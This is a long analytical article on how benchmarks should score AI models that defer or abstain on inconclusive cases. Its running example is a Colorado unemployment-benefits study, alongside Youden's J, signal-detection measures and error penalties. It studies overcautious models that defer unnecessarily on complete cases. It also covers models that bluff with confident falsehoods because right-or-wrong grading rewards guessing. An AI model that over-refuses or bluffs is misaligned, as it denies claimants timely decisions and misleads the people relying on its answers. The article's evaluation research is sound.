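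Kimi K2.6 rises eight places and Claude Haiku 5.5 rises ten because they decline more often. No other model moves by more than four places. The result for Claude Haiku 5.5 is less reliable because Epstein tested the three newest Claude models through a different service, which may have added its own instructions. That service could have caused some of the model's declines.

Kimi K2.6 doesn't have this problem. Its accuracy is close to DeepSeek V4 Flash's (61.8% and 60.6%), but it made 32 confident errors to DeepSeek's 51. The gap in confident errors is about 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 24 by Miller's formula for the difference between two models. A clinic that sends declined questions to a doctor would have good reason to prefer Kimi K2.6, despite the models' similar accuracy.

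These declines probably mostly reflect missing knowledge, because all 137 questions have an answer in the Australian rules. The ranking by confident errors therefore shows that giving credit for caution can change the models' order, but not that a model can identify an inconclusive case.

Adding AusClinBench's five open questions to the accuracy score would barely affect the top of the ranking. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 got all five right and GPT-6 Astra Pro got all five wrong, GPT-6 Astra Pro would still lead by 89.4% to 86.6%. Open questions would make up only 3.5% of the questions scored, compared with 56% in the Colorado test. Epstein doesn't rank models on the open questions because five answers per model are too few.

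Unanswerable questions can also widen the gap between two models without changing their order. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% on ordinary questions from RACE, a reading test, and Qwen3-32B scored 91.6%. After the researchers removed the correct options, Gemini gave a false answer to 21% of the RACE questions, while the Qwen models did so on at least 90%. Gemini's lead over Qwen3-32B grew from about 5 points to at least 69.

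Model rankings also depend on the type of unanswerable question. No model in AbstentionBench led on every dataset. OpenAI's o1 abstained better than GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but not in general. More accurate models tended to abstain better on math problems with missing context, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. A benchmark writer could therefore change the rankings by choosing different kinds of unanswerable questions, even if their number stayed the same.

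In EarthRecord, the strongest models differ more on complete cases than on inconclusive ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one run out of 36 when the evidence is insufficient, but their abstention rates on recognition questions differ by about 35 percentage points. With the standard prompt, the Colorado models scored similarly on complete cases but very differently on inconclusive ones. If newer models generally defer whenever a fact is missing, the rankings may depend mostly on how often they also defer on complete cases.

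SG-LegalClarify could better test whether rankings change in law, because it tests 19 models on 760 pairs of complete and inconclusive scenarios. But Scale's announcement contains only averages and the highest overall scores. Separate results for each model on the two types of scenario would show whether the models that score highest when the facts are complete also score highest when facts are missing.

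## Does more deferral show that a model can tell when facts are missing?

More deferral does not by itself show that a model can tell when facts are missing. A model may defer on more inconclusive cases because the prompt lists "inconclusive" as a possible reply (permission), because it defers more on all cases (caution), or because it defers specifically on the cases where facts are missing (discrimination).

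Suppose a model reads two versions of the pay-cut file, one with the worker's written protest and one without. A model that can tell when facts are missing answers "eligible" to the first and "cannot determine" to the second. An overcautious model answers "cannot determine" to both. If the prompt doesn't offer "cannot determine" as an answer, a model may answer "eligible" to both, even if it would have deferred on the second given that option.

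A benefits office mainly needs discrimination. Permission takes one line in a prompt, and caution alone sends complete claims back for needless investigation.

### What the Colorado prompts allowed

The standard prompt in the Colorado study gave models little permission to defer. It requested a clear determination without mentioning "inconclusive", and it instructed models to answer the exact question, which in the pay-cut case was whether the claimant is eligible.

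Afane and colleagues describe the low scores with this prompt as "a fundamental failure to recognize the limits of available information". The 15% average supports only the narrower claim that these four systems, when asked for a decision, rarely reported without being asked to that the file was incomplete. That matters in practice because a busy adjudicator might word a question in much the same way. But the average can't show how many gaps the models would have reported if the prompt had listed deferral as an option.

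The prompt did not rule out deferral completely, since GPT 5.2 still deferred on most of the cases with four missing facts.

The enhanced prompt doesn't isolate the effect of permission to defer either, because it changed several instructions at once. It named "Inconclusive" as a possible reply, which gave that permission. The ban on assuming unstated facts may have made models more cautious. The instruction to check each statutory requirement may have helped them tell when facts were missing, since a model that goes through the requirements is more likely to notice that nobody mentioned an objection. Letting models assume that routine conditions were met should have reduced unneeded deferrals, which may be why Sonnet 4.5 improved on complete cases.

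A third prompt could have added just one sentence to the standard prompt, such as "You may answer 'inconclusive'," to separate the effect of permission from the rest.

### Measuring discrimination with Youden's J

W. J. Youden proposed an index for rating diagnostic tests in 1950. Applied to deferral, it is

J = deferral rate on inconclusive cases − deferral rate on complete cases.

A system that always defers scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never defers scores 0 − 0 = 0. Deferring at random also gives about 0. A perfect system scores 1, and a system that defers more often on complete cases than on incomplete ones scores below 0.

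Suppose one model defers on 80 of 100 inconclusive cases and 10 of 100 complete ones. Its J is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A second model defers on 90 of the inconclusive cases and 60 of the complete ones, so its J is 0.30. The second model has the higher deferral score but is much worse at telling the two kinds of case apart.

Deferring on more cases at random can't raise a positive J. If the first model also deferred on a random half of the cases it decided, it would defer on 90 inconclusive cases and 55 complete ones, and its J would fall by half, to 0.35.

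Afane and colleagues don't report how often models deferred on complete cases. But if a model gets a share C of complete cases right, it can't have deferred on more than 1 − C of them. With I as the deferral rate on inconclusive cases, J must therefore satisfy

I + C − 1 ≤ J ≤ I.

J equals the lower bound if every error on a complete case was an unneeded deferral, and the upper bound if every error was a wrong decision. For GPT 5.2 with the standard prompt, these bounds are 0.30 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.15 and 0.30.

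| System | J with the standard prompt | J with the enhanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.08 to 0.08 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| NotebookLM | −0.02 to 0.08 | Not tested |

With the standard prompt, the results for Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM are consistent with being unable to tell when facts are missing. The enhanced prompt raised J for all three models that used it. For GPT 5.2, the increase was at least 0.28, with a 95% interval for sampling error of about 0.15 to 0.41 around that minimum. Deferring more on every question can't explain such a gain.

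For SPEC, the checklist method, J is between 0.78 and 0.89. SPEC ran on Sonnet 4.5, and even its lower bound is far above 0.44, the highest J possible for the same model with the enhanced prompt. The comparison with GPT 5.2 is less clear, because GPT 5.2's range with the enhanced prompt contains SPEC's entire range.

The bounds also leave some of the study's other gains in doubt. For the prompting method Reflexion, J was between 0.40 and 0.56 without explicit instructions to look for gaps and between 0.41 and 0.91 with them, so the model may have become more cautious without getting better at finding gaps. The ranges also overlap for three of the other four methods. For the fourth, chain-of-thought, they are only 0.04 apart, which could be sampling error.

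### When a lower bar for deferring raises J

J is an imperfect measure of discrimination because it can rise without a model getting better at detecting missing facts. A model may detect signs that something is missing but defer only when those signs are very strong. If it also deferred on weaker signs, it could turn many premature determinations into correct deferrals while adding only a few unneeded ones, which would raise J.

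Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the bar from the ability. If H is the deferral rate on inconclusive cases and F is the rate on complete ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes the two types of case, and a higher c means it defers only on stronger signs of missing information. The formulas assume that the strength of these signs is normally distributed, with equal spread for both types of case.

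In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking flights. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but decline or ask a question in the other, for example because a detail is missing or the instructions conflict. They then added either a mild sentence permitting the agent to ask or decline, or a strict policy requiring it to check for problems first. The rates and J below are calculated from the published d′ and c.

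| Model and added instruction | Held back when it should | Held back when it shouldn't | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 46% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mild | 62% | 15% | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict | 69% | 10% | 0.59 | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none | 80% | 19% | 0.61 | 1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 94% | 41% | 0.53 | 1.77 |

The mild sentence raised DeepSeek's J by 0.09 but barely changed its d′, so it mostly lowered the model's threshold for deferring. The strict policy lowered that threshold for Claude Opus 4.7 too, but this model already deferred often, and its J fell. For DeepSeek, the strict policy also improved its ability to tell when facts were missing. But the researchers wrote that policy with full knowledge of the benchmark's categories, so it might help less on unfamiliar problems.

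Similarly, in research on refusing unsafe requests, Gupta and Tanwisuth's *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that prompts mainly changed how readily 13 models refused. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that even a stated penalty for wrong answers only partly changes abstention.

A lower bar for deferring could account for GPT 5.2's whole improvement in Colorado only if it had deferred on no more than about one of the 111 complete cases with the standard prompt. If it had deferred on 5% of them, its d′ would have been about 1.1, compared with at least 1.7 with the enhanced prompt. The number of unneeded deferrals with the standard prompt would help settle the question. Across the four systems, it was probably more than one or two, because Afane and colleagues describe checks on availability and past wages as the most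 common issues and added the assumption about routine conditions to deal with them. But they don't give a figure for GPT 5.2.

### An etiquette test that combined two decisions

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, audited NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In its easiest version, a model reads a story and a rule of thumb, then answers "yes", "no" or "neither" when asked whether the behavior is acceptable. For the "neither" items, the benchmark's creators paired a story with an irrelevant rule from another culture. In one item, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, but the rule is about wearing neat clothes.

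The model has to decide whether the rule applies and, if it does, whether the behavior follows it. It gives one answer for both decisions, and the original prompt doesn't explain what "neither" means.

A legal test that offers "eligible", "ineligible" and "cannot determine" has the same structure as NormAd-ETI. The model has to decide whether the file contains enough information and, if it does, whether the claimant is eligible. The gaps differ, since Maria's story has an irrelevant rule and the pay-cut file is missing a fact. The NormAd-ETI percentages therefore can't be used to predict how models will handle benefits claims, but both tests have the same scoring problem.

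Singh and colleagues tried several prompts on five small open models and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are the averages when the models could see the rule:

| Prompt | "Neither" items correct | Yes/no items correct | Yes/no items answered "neither" | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 92% | 5% | 0.42 |
| Permits "neither" without defining it | 66% | 89% | 9% | 0.57 |
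| Defines only "neither" | 80% | 79% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Defines all three answers | 73% | 93% | 5% | 0.68 |
| Four options covering relevance and acceptability | 94% | 55% | 44% | 0.49 |

The second prompt adds only an instruction to choose "neither" if the situation is not clearly a yes or a no. This instruction doesn't mention irrelevant rules, yet it raised correct "neither" answers by 19 points. Defining "neither" as meaning that the rule does not apply added another 14 points, but left accuracy on yes/no items 13 points lower than with the original prompt.

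The four-option prompt produced the highest accuracy on the "neither" items, 94%, but it also led models to treat 44% of the yes/no items as if the rule were irrelevant. Defining all three answers gave the best J and left accuracy on yes/no items intact. A legal prompt might similarly avoid some unnecessary deferrals by explaining when a file is complete as well as when it is inconclusive.

Singh and colleagues also tested the two decisions separately. In one test, models judged only whether the rule applied to the behavior. In the other, they had to answer yes or no about stories where the rule did apply. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had recognized just 9% of the "neither" items with the original prompt. When asked only whether the rule applied, it reached a J of 0.76, so the original score had hidden most of its ability to judge this.

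They then checked whether the models decided if a rule applied separately from whether the behavior broke it. A rule about greeting a host applies equally to a guest who greets her and a guest who doesn't, so models should answer "does not apply" equally often in both cases. For the two frontier models, the rates differed by less than one percentage point. The five small models gave that answer 6 to 60 percentage points more often when the behavior broke the rule, so the behavior influenced their judgment of whether the rule applied. The equivalent check in a legal test would be whether a model defers more often on complete cases when the worker is eligible than when the worker is ineligible.

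The hardest version of NormAd-ETI gives the model only a country's name, not the rule. With the four-option prompt, models still answered "neither" on 69% of the items where it was correct, but they also did so on 59% of the yes/no items, for a J of only 0.10. They couldn't judge whether a rule applied without seeing it. Similarly, a model can't be expected to notice the missing objection in the pay-cut file if its legal materials don't mention that an objection is required. The Colorado study avoided this problem by giving every system the state's guidance.

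The audit covers only one benchmark, and two frontier models are too few to show that frontier models in general separate the decisions this well.

### Deferrals caused by the extra option

Giving a model the option to defer can make it defer on questions it could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three lightweight models 1,000 logic questions whose correct answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 62% to 23% on one of the two question sets.

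The models chose the option almost as often when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". In one reply, a model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then took the questions on which the models had abstained and removed the extra option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, the share it knows is

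2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32.

By this estimate, about a third of the unneeded abstentions were on questions the models could answer.

However, on 600 other questions where "Unknown" was the correct answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, so their J was 0.851 − 0.345, or about 0.51. The extra option produced many unneeded deferrals, but the models could still tell fairly well when facts were missing.

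The effect may be smaller in other tests. Adding "Unknown" to questions that already had four options lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and Google's larger Gemma models were less affected than the smaller ones. But a choice between "eligible" and "ineligible" is more like true/false than a four-option question, so some of GPT 5.2's losses on complete cases with the enhanced prompt could have come from the extra option alone.

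### Models that detect a gap and answer anyway

A model with a low deferral score can also have some ability to detect missing information. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on altered math problems, many of which lacked necessary information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and explain why if a problem lacked sufficient information. They did so on only 17% to 54% of the 284 unanswerable problems in the main test.

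The researchers then trained a linear probe for each model, which is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Given a random pair of problems, one answerable and one unanswerable, the probes rated the unanswerable one as more likely to be unanswerable 88% to 94% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about which problems were unanswerable, even when the models' answers didn't reflect it.

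This doesn't prove that the models knew, in the ordinary sense, that the problems were unanswerable. The probes were trained on 2,000 labeled pairs of problems, and they may have learned to detect side effects of a missing fact, such as reasoning that goes in circles. The researchers also interrupted the models and asked them to explain why a problem was unanswerable. Many explanations were correct, but the question itself revealed that something was wrong.

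A further experiment suggests that the models could use the information. When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the researchers inserted a reminder to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything was missing. For a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 70% to 67%. Using the same bounds as before, J was between −0.09 and 0.21 without the reminders and between 0.41 and 0.74 with them.

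These models are small and the problems are mathematical, so the finding may not apply to GPT 5.2 or to benefits claims. But it gives another possible explanation for Colorado's 15%, which is that the models detected some of the gaps without reporting them. Researchers could test this by asking a separate question about the same file, such as "Does the file show whether the worker objected?" If a model correctly answers "no" and still decides the claim, then either it doesn't treat the objection as relevant or its threshold for deferring is too high.

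### What a single combined score measures

The overall score on a test like Colorado's combines at least four quantities. Let D be the deferral rate on complete cases and A the model's accuracy on the complete cases it does decide. The overall score is then

S = (1 − p) × (1 − D) × A + p × I.

A reflects how well the model applies the law when it has the facts. D and I both depend on permission, caution and discrimination, and the benchmark's author chooses p. A change in any of these could raise S.

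Two methods in the Colorado study both scored 71% overall. Tree-of-thoughts without the extra gap instructions got 81% of complete cases and 64% of inconclusive ones right. Multi-agent debate with those instructions got 50% of complete cases and 87% of inconclusive ones right. An agency using the second method would make fewer premature determinations, but half of its complete claims would get a wrong decision or an unneeded deferral.

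Even models with similar J values can behave very differently. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on When2Call, a test of whether a model should use a software tool, and reports their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on cases that need the tool and on cases that don't. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64, which correspond to J values of 0.30 and 0.28. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Similarly, two models could have similar J values even if one decided nearly every claim and the other deferred on most of them, so J is only informative alongside the two deferral rates used to calculate it.

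## How should deferral be scored?

A deferral should earn full credit on an inconclusive case and none on a complete one. Unlike a deferral, "I don't know" expresses ignorance of an answer that exists, so it should score below a right answer but above a wrong one.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and any other reply earns 0. A model with probability q of being right earns q points on average by answering and 0 by replying "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

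Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Developers compare and tune models using such scores, so a model that admits uncertainty ranks below one that bluffs. They published a revised version with tests on newer models in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

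Both versions survey ten benchmarks that appear on popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale. "I don't know" might still earn only 3 or 4 points there for being unhelpful, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors earns 5 or 6. The survey is small, dates from mid-2025 and includes no legal benchmarks.

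Results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The first three columns of figures are from Kalai and colleagues, and the scores are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 0 | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

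o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 0.08 points. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below a system that answers "I don't know" to every question, which gets 0.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

If each error costs L points, a model with a probability q of being right can expect

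q − (1 − q) × L

points from answering. This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" when q is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, the benchmark writer therefore sets the penalty at

L = t ÷ (1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Take a threshold of 0.75 and the question of how long Colorado disqualifies a worker dismissed for gross misconduct. A model that is 60% sure of "26 weeks" can expect 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know". At 90% sure, it can expect 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 points and should answer. At exactly 75%, the two replies are worth the same. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in *Nature*.)

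A benchmark can get the same effect without negative scores by awarding 1 point for a right answer, t points for "I don't know" and 0 for an error.

The idea that deferring can be better than answering wrongly is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The system should reject the input when its most probable class is not probable enough. Some school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers.

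Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric". A model can't adjust to an unstated penalty, and the right amount of caution depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for an elevator's weight limit.

A test on SimpleQA used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A check made each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, the check lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it made the models more reliable.

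When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the model never abstained and instead used the check to choose the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The four frontier models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. Dongsun Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on questions that all had answers, and found that the threshold had almost no effect on how often they abstained.

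At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but with that line, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. It was already about 93% at the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise but still fell by 5.5 points.

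These models were mostly responding to being allowed to abstain. A sentence that permitted abstention without mentioning any threshold produced an abstention rate of 55%. Some decisions also contradicted each other. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure, but one model failed to do this on 40% of its questions.

A high abstention rate under a stated penalty doesn't show that the penalty affected how often the model abstains. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same questions at several penalties and comparing its abstention rates.

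Evaluators can also check whether a model abstains on the right questions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for a best guess after each abstention. When told it could say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. A longer prompt asked for a confidence estimate, gave some principles about honesty and stated the scoring, which was 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 70%. With the longer prompt, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right.

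### A leaderboard that penalizes errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, penalizes wrong answers on the public leaderboard for its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test. The test asks factual questions in fields that include law, health and software engineering. Its Net Score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and doesn't penalize a refusal to answer. The score runs from −100 to 100, and it is 0 if a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

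By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The approximate shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

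Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, while Gemini 4 Carbon is much less likely to give a false answer. Carbon scores higher, but its lead disappears if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not right. This number is misleading by itself, because a system that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three by Net Score, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gives 22 wrong answers and declines 10 questions, its rate is 22 ÷ 32, or 69%. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, the rate becomes 22 ÷ 31, or 71%.

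Errors count for less in the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Why inconclusive cases need a different rule

The penalty rule and the Net Score give no points for declining, which suits questions that have answers. But when a case file is inconclusive, "cannot determine" is the correct answer. If deferrals earned 0 points, a perfect system would score only 111 out of 250 on the Colorado test.

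Some tests already count a non-answer as correct. Kalai and colleagues mention one, BBQ, which tests for social bias. One of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that this is unknown.

A model can also apply the threshold rule to the wrong probability. If 95% of workers who quit over a pay cut had objected to it first, a model with a threshold of 0.75 might answer "eligible" on the pay-cut file. That answer would still be premature, so the threshold should apply to the probability that the file settles the outcome, not the probability that the worker objected.

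A test with both kinds of case could use these scores:

| Reply | Complete case | Inconclusive case |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 1 | Impossible |
| Wrong decision or premature determination | −L | −L |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "Cannot determine" | 0 | 1 |

"I don't know" earns nothing on an inconclusive case because it doesn't tell the adjudicator that the file has a gap.

These scores change when it pays to decide. Suppose a model knows the law and is unsure only whether the file is complete. If r is the probability that it is, deciding earns r − (1 − r) × L on average and deferring earns 1 − r. Deciding is better when

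r > (1 + L) ÷ (2 + L).

With a penalty of 3, the model should decide only if it is at least 80% sure that the file is complete, compared with 75% if deferral earned nothing. With no penalty, it should still defer unless the file is more likely complete than not. So once a test includes inconclusive cases and accepts "cannot determine", guessing about missing facts no longer improves ordinary accuracy.

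A benchmark that includes inconclusive cases but doesn't penalize errors still rewards guesses about the law. A model that sees a complete file but doesn't know the rule will score higher on average by picking "eligible" or "ineligible" at random than by deferring. To discourage guesses about both missing facts and the law, a benchmark needs inconclusive cases and a penalty for errors.

### Combining the two kinds of case

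A benchmark can combine its results on complete and inconclusive cases in several ways. The simplest is to average the two percentages, so that each kind of case counts for half of the score however many items it has. Another is to use paired items and give credit only if the model gets both versions right.

The table applies both methods to the scores Afane and colleagues report for the enhanced prompt and for SPEC. The Colorado test has no published results for pairs, so the last column shows the range possible if every complete case had an inconclusive twin and the scores stayed the same.

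| System | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases | Equal weighting | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 68% | 90% | 79% | 58–68% |
| Gemini 3 | 88% | 65% | 76.5% | 53–65% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 44% | 67% | 34–44% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% | 78–89% |
| Always defer | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Equal weighting makes scores easier to compare between tests with different mixes of complete and inconclusive cases. It also counts a percentage point on either type of case the same, which may not suit any real office. GPT 5.2's lead of 2.5 points over Gemini 3 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the two are effectively tied.

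Pair scoring is stricter because a system must get both the complete case and its inconclusive twin right. A system that always defers gets half marks under equal weighting, and one that never defers gets at most half, but both score zero on pairs. Pair scoring can also reveal a model that ignores the missing fact. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 complete cases and 50 of their 100 inconclusive twins right. The first model gets both versions right in 50 pairs. The second gives the same reply to both versions of every case. In 50 pairs that reply is the correct answer to the complete case, and in the other 50 it defers. The two models have the same average, but the second scores zero on pairs because removing the decisive fact never changes its reply.

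However, a failed pair doesn't show whether the model missed the gap, deferred on the complete version or misapplied the law. Pair scores are most useful alongside separate results for each kind of case, as in Epstein's test on Australian medical rules.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Neither method accounts for some errors doing more harm than others. An agency could instead assign a penalty to each type of error. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error on a complete case and k for a premature determination. For 100 complete and 100 inconclusive cases, the total penalty is the number of errors on complete cases plus k times the number of premature determinations.

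| System | Total cost | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 32 + 10k | 37 | 40 | 42 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 + 35k | 29.5 | 40 | 47 | 117 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 + 56k | 38 | 54.8 | 66 | 178 |
| SPEC | 11 + 11k | 16.5 | 19.8 | 22 | 44 |
| Always defer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT 5.2 makes 20 more errors than Gemini 3 on complete cases and 25 fewer on inconclusive ones, so it is the better choice when k exceeds 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8. Because of sampling error, the data are consistent with a threshold anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5. The threshold also depends on the proportion of inconclusive cases. If only a quarter of cases were inconclusive, k would have to exceed 2.4.

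If a premature determination is considered three times as bad as an error on a complete case (k = 3), Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5 incur a higher penalty than a system that sends back every file unread. An agency that accepts this weighting would do better without either model, at least with this prompt and mix of cases.

The calculation treats all errors on complete cases alike, but an unneeded deferral may lead only to a phone call and a few days' delay, which is usually much less harmful than a wrong denial. Suppose a wrong decision on a complete case also carries a penalty of k, and an unneeded deferral carries a penalty of 1. If all of GPT 5.2's errors on complete cases were wrong decisions and all of Gemini 3's were unneeded deferrals, then at k = 3 GPT 5.2's total penalty would be 126 and Gemini 3's would be 117, making Gemini 3 the better choice. This split is unlikely, because GPT 5.2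 made many of its errors only after the prompt told it to look for gaps, but the published results don't rule it out.

Benchmarks should therefore report the number of right decisions, wrong decisions, unneeded deferrals, right deferrals and premature determinations for each model. Readers could then weight each outcome themselves. An agency may not know its exact value of k, but it can often tell whether k is above or below 1, and here that largely determines which model to use.

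Choosing k also sets how cautious a model should be. Suppose again that a model knows the law, and that u is the probability that a decisive fact is missing. Deciding has an expected penalty of k × u, and deferring has an expected penalty of 1 − u, so the model should defer when u exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). At k = 3, this threshold is 25%.

### Conditional answers, bare deferrals and questions

A model's reply can fall between deciding and deferring. For the pay-cut file, the reply might be "eligible if the worker objected", or a question about whether the worker did. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and questions.

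Policies often call for conditional answers, and answer keys can get them wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines an item from ConditionalQA, a dataset whose answers can come with a list of conditions. An employer announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and the question is whether this is acceptable. The answer key gives an unconditional "yes", although the policy says that employers should always consult. The case leaves out some facts, and it is unclear whether a partial consultation would be enough, so the paper's audit doesn't simply change the key to "no".

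A fair way to grade such replies is to give two separate marks, one for leaving the outcome open and one for identifying the missing fact. For the inconclusive version of the pay-cut case, the marks would be:

| Reply | Leaves the outcome open | Identifies the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Eligible." | No | No |
| "Eligible, assuming the worker objected." | No | Yes |
| "Cannot determine." | Yes | No |
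| "Cannot determine without the worker's job title." | Yes | No |
| "Cannot determine. The file doesn't show an objection." | Yes | Yes |
| "Eligible if the worker objected, otherwise ineligible." | Yes | Yes |
| "Did the worker object to the new rate?" | Yes | Yes |

The second and sixth replies contain almost the same information, but an adjudicator could act on them differently. "Eligible, assuming the worker objected" gives a decision, and a busy reader may approve the claim without checking the assumption. "Eligible if the worker objected, otherwise ineligible" makes clear that someone has to find out whether the worker objected. The shorter "eligible if the worker objected" should also count as leaving the outcome open, because it doesn't say the condition is met.

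On the complete version, where the file contains the worker's written protest, the same answer, "eligible if the worker objected", should be scored as an unneeded deferral because the model missed a fact in the file. An answer that only adds a harmless reminder, such as "eligible, provided the worker keeps filing weekly claims", should still count as a decision.

A bare "cannot determine" prevents a premature determination but leaves the adjudicator to work out what information is missing. The Colorado test still gives it full credit, and also gives full credit to a deferral that cites the wrong reason, such as the missing job title.

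This could inflate scores considerably, because identifying what information is missing is hard. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a test of logic and math problems that are each missing a piece of information. Models that could solve the full problems chose the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time.

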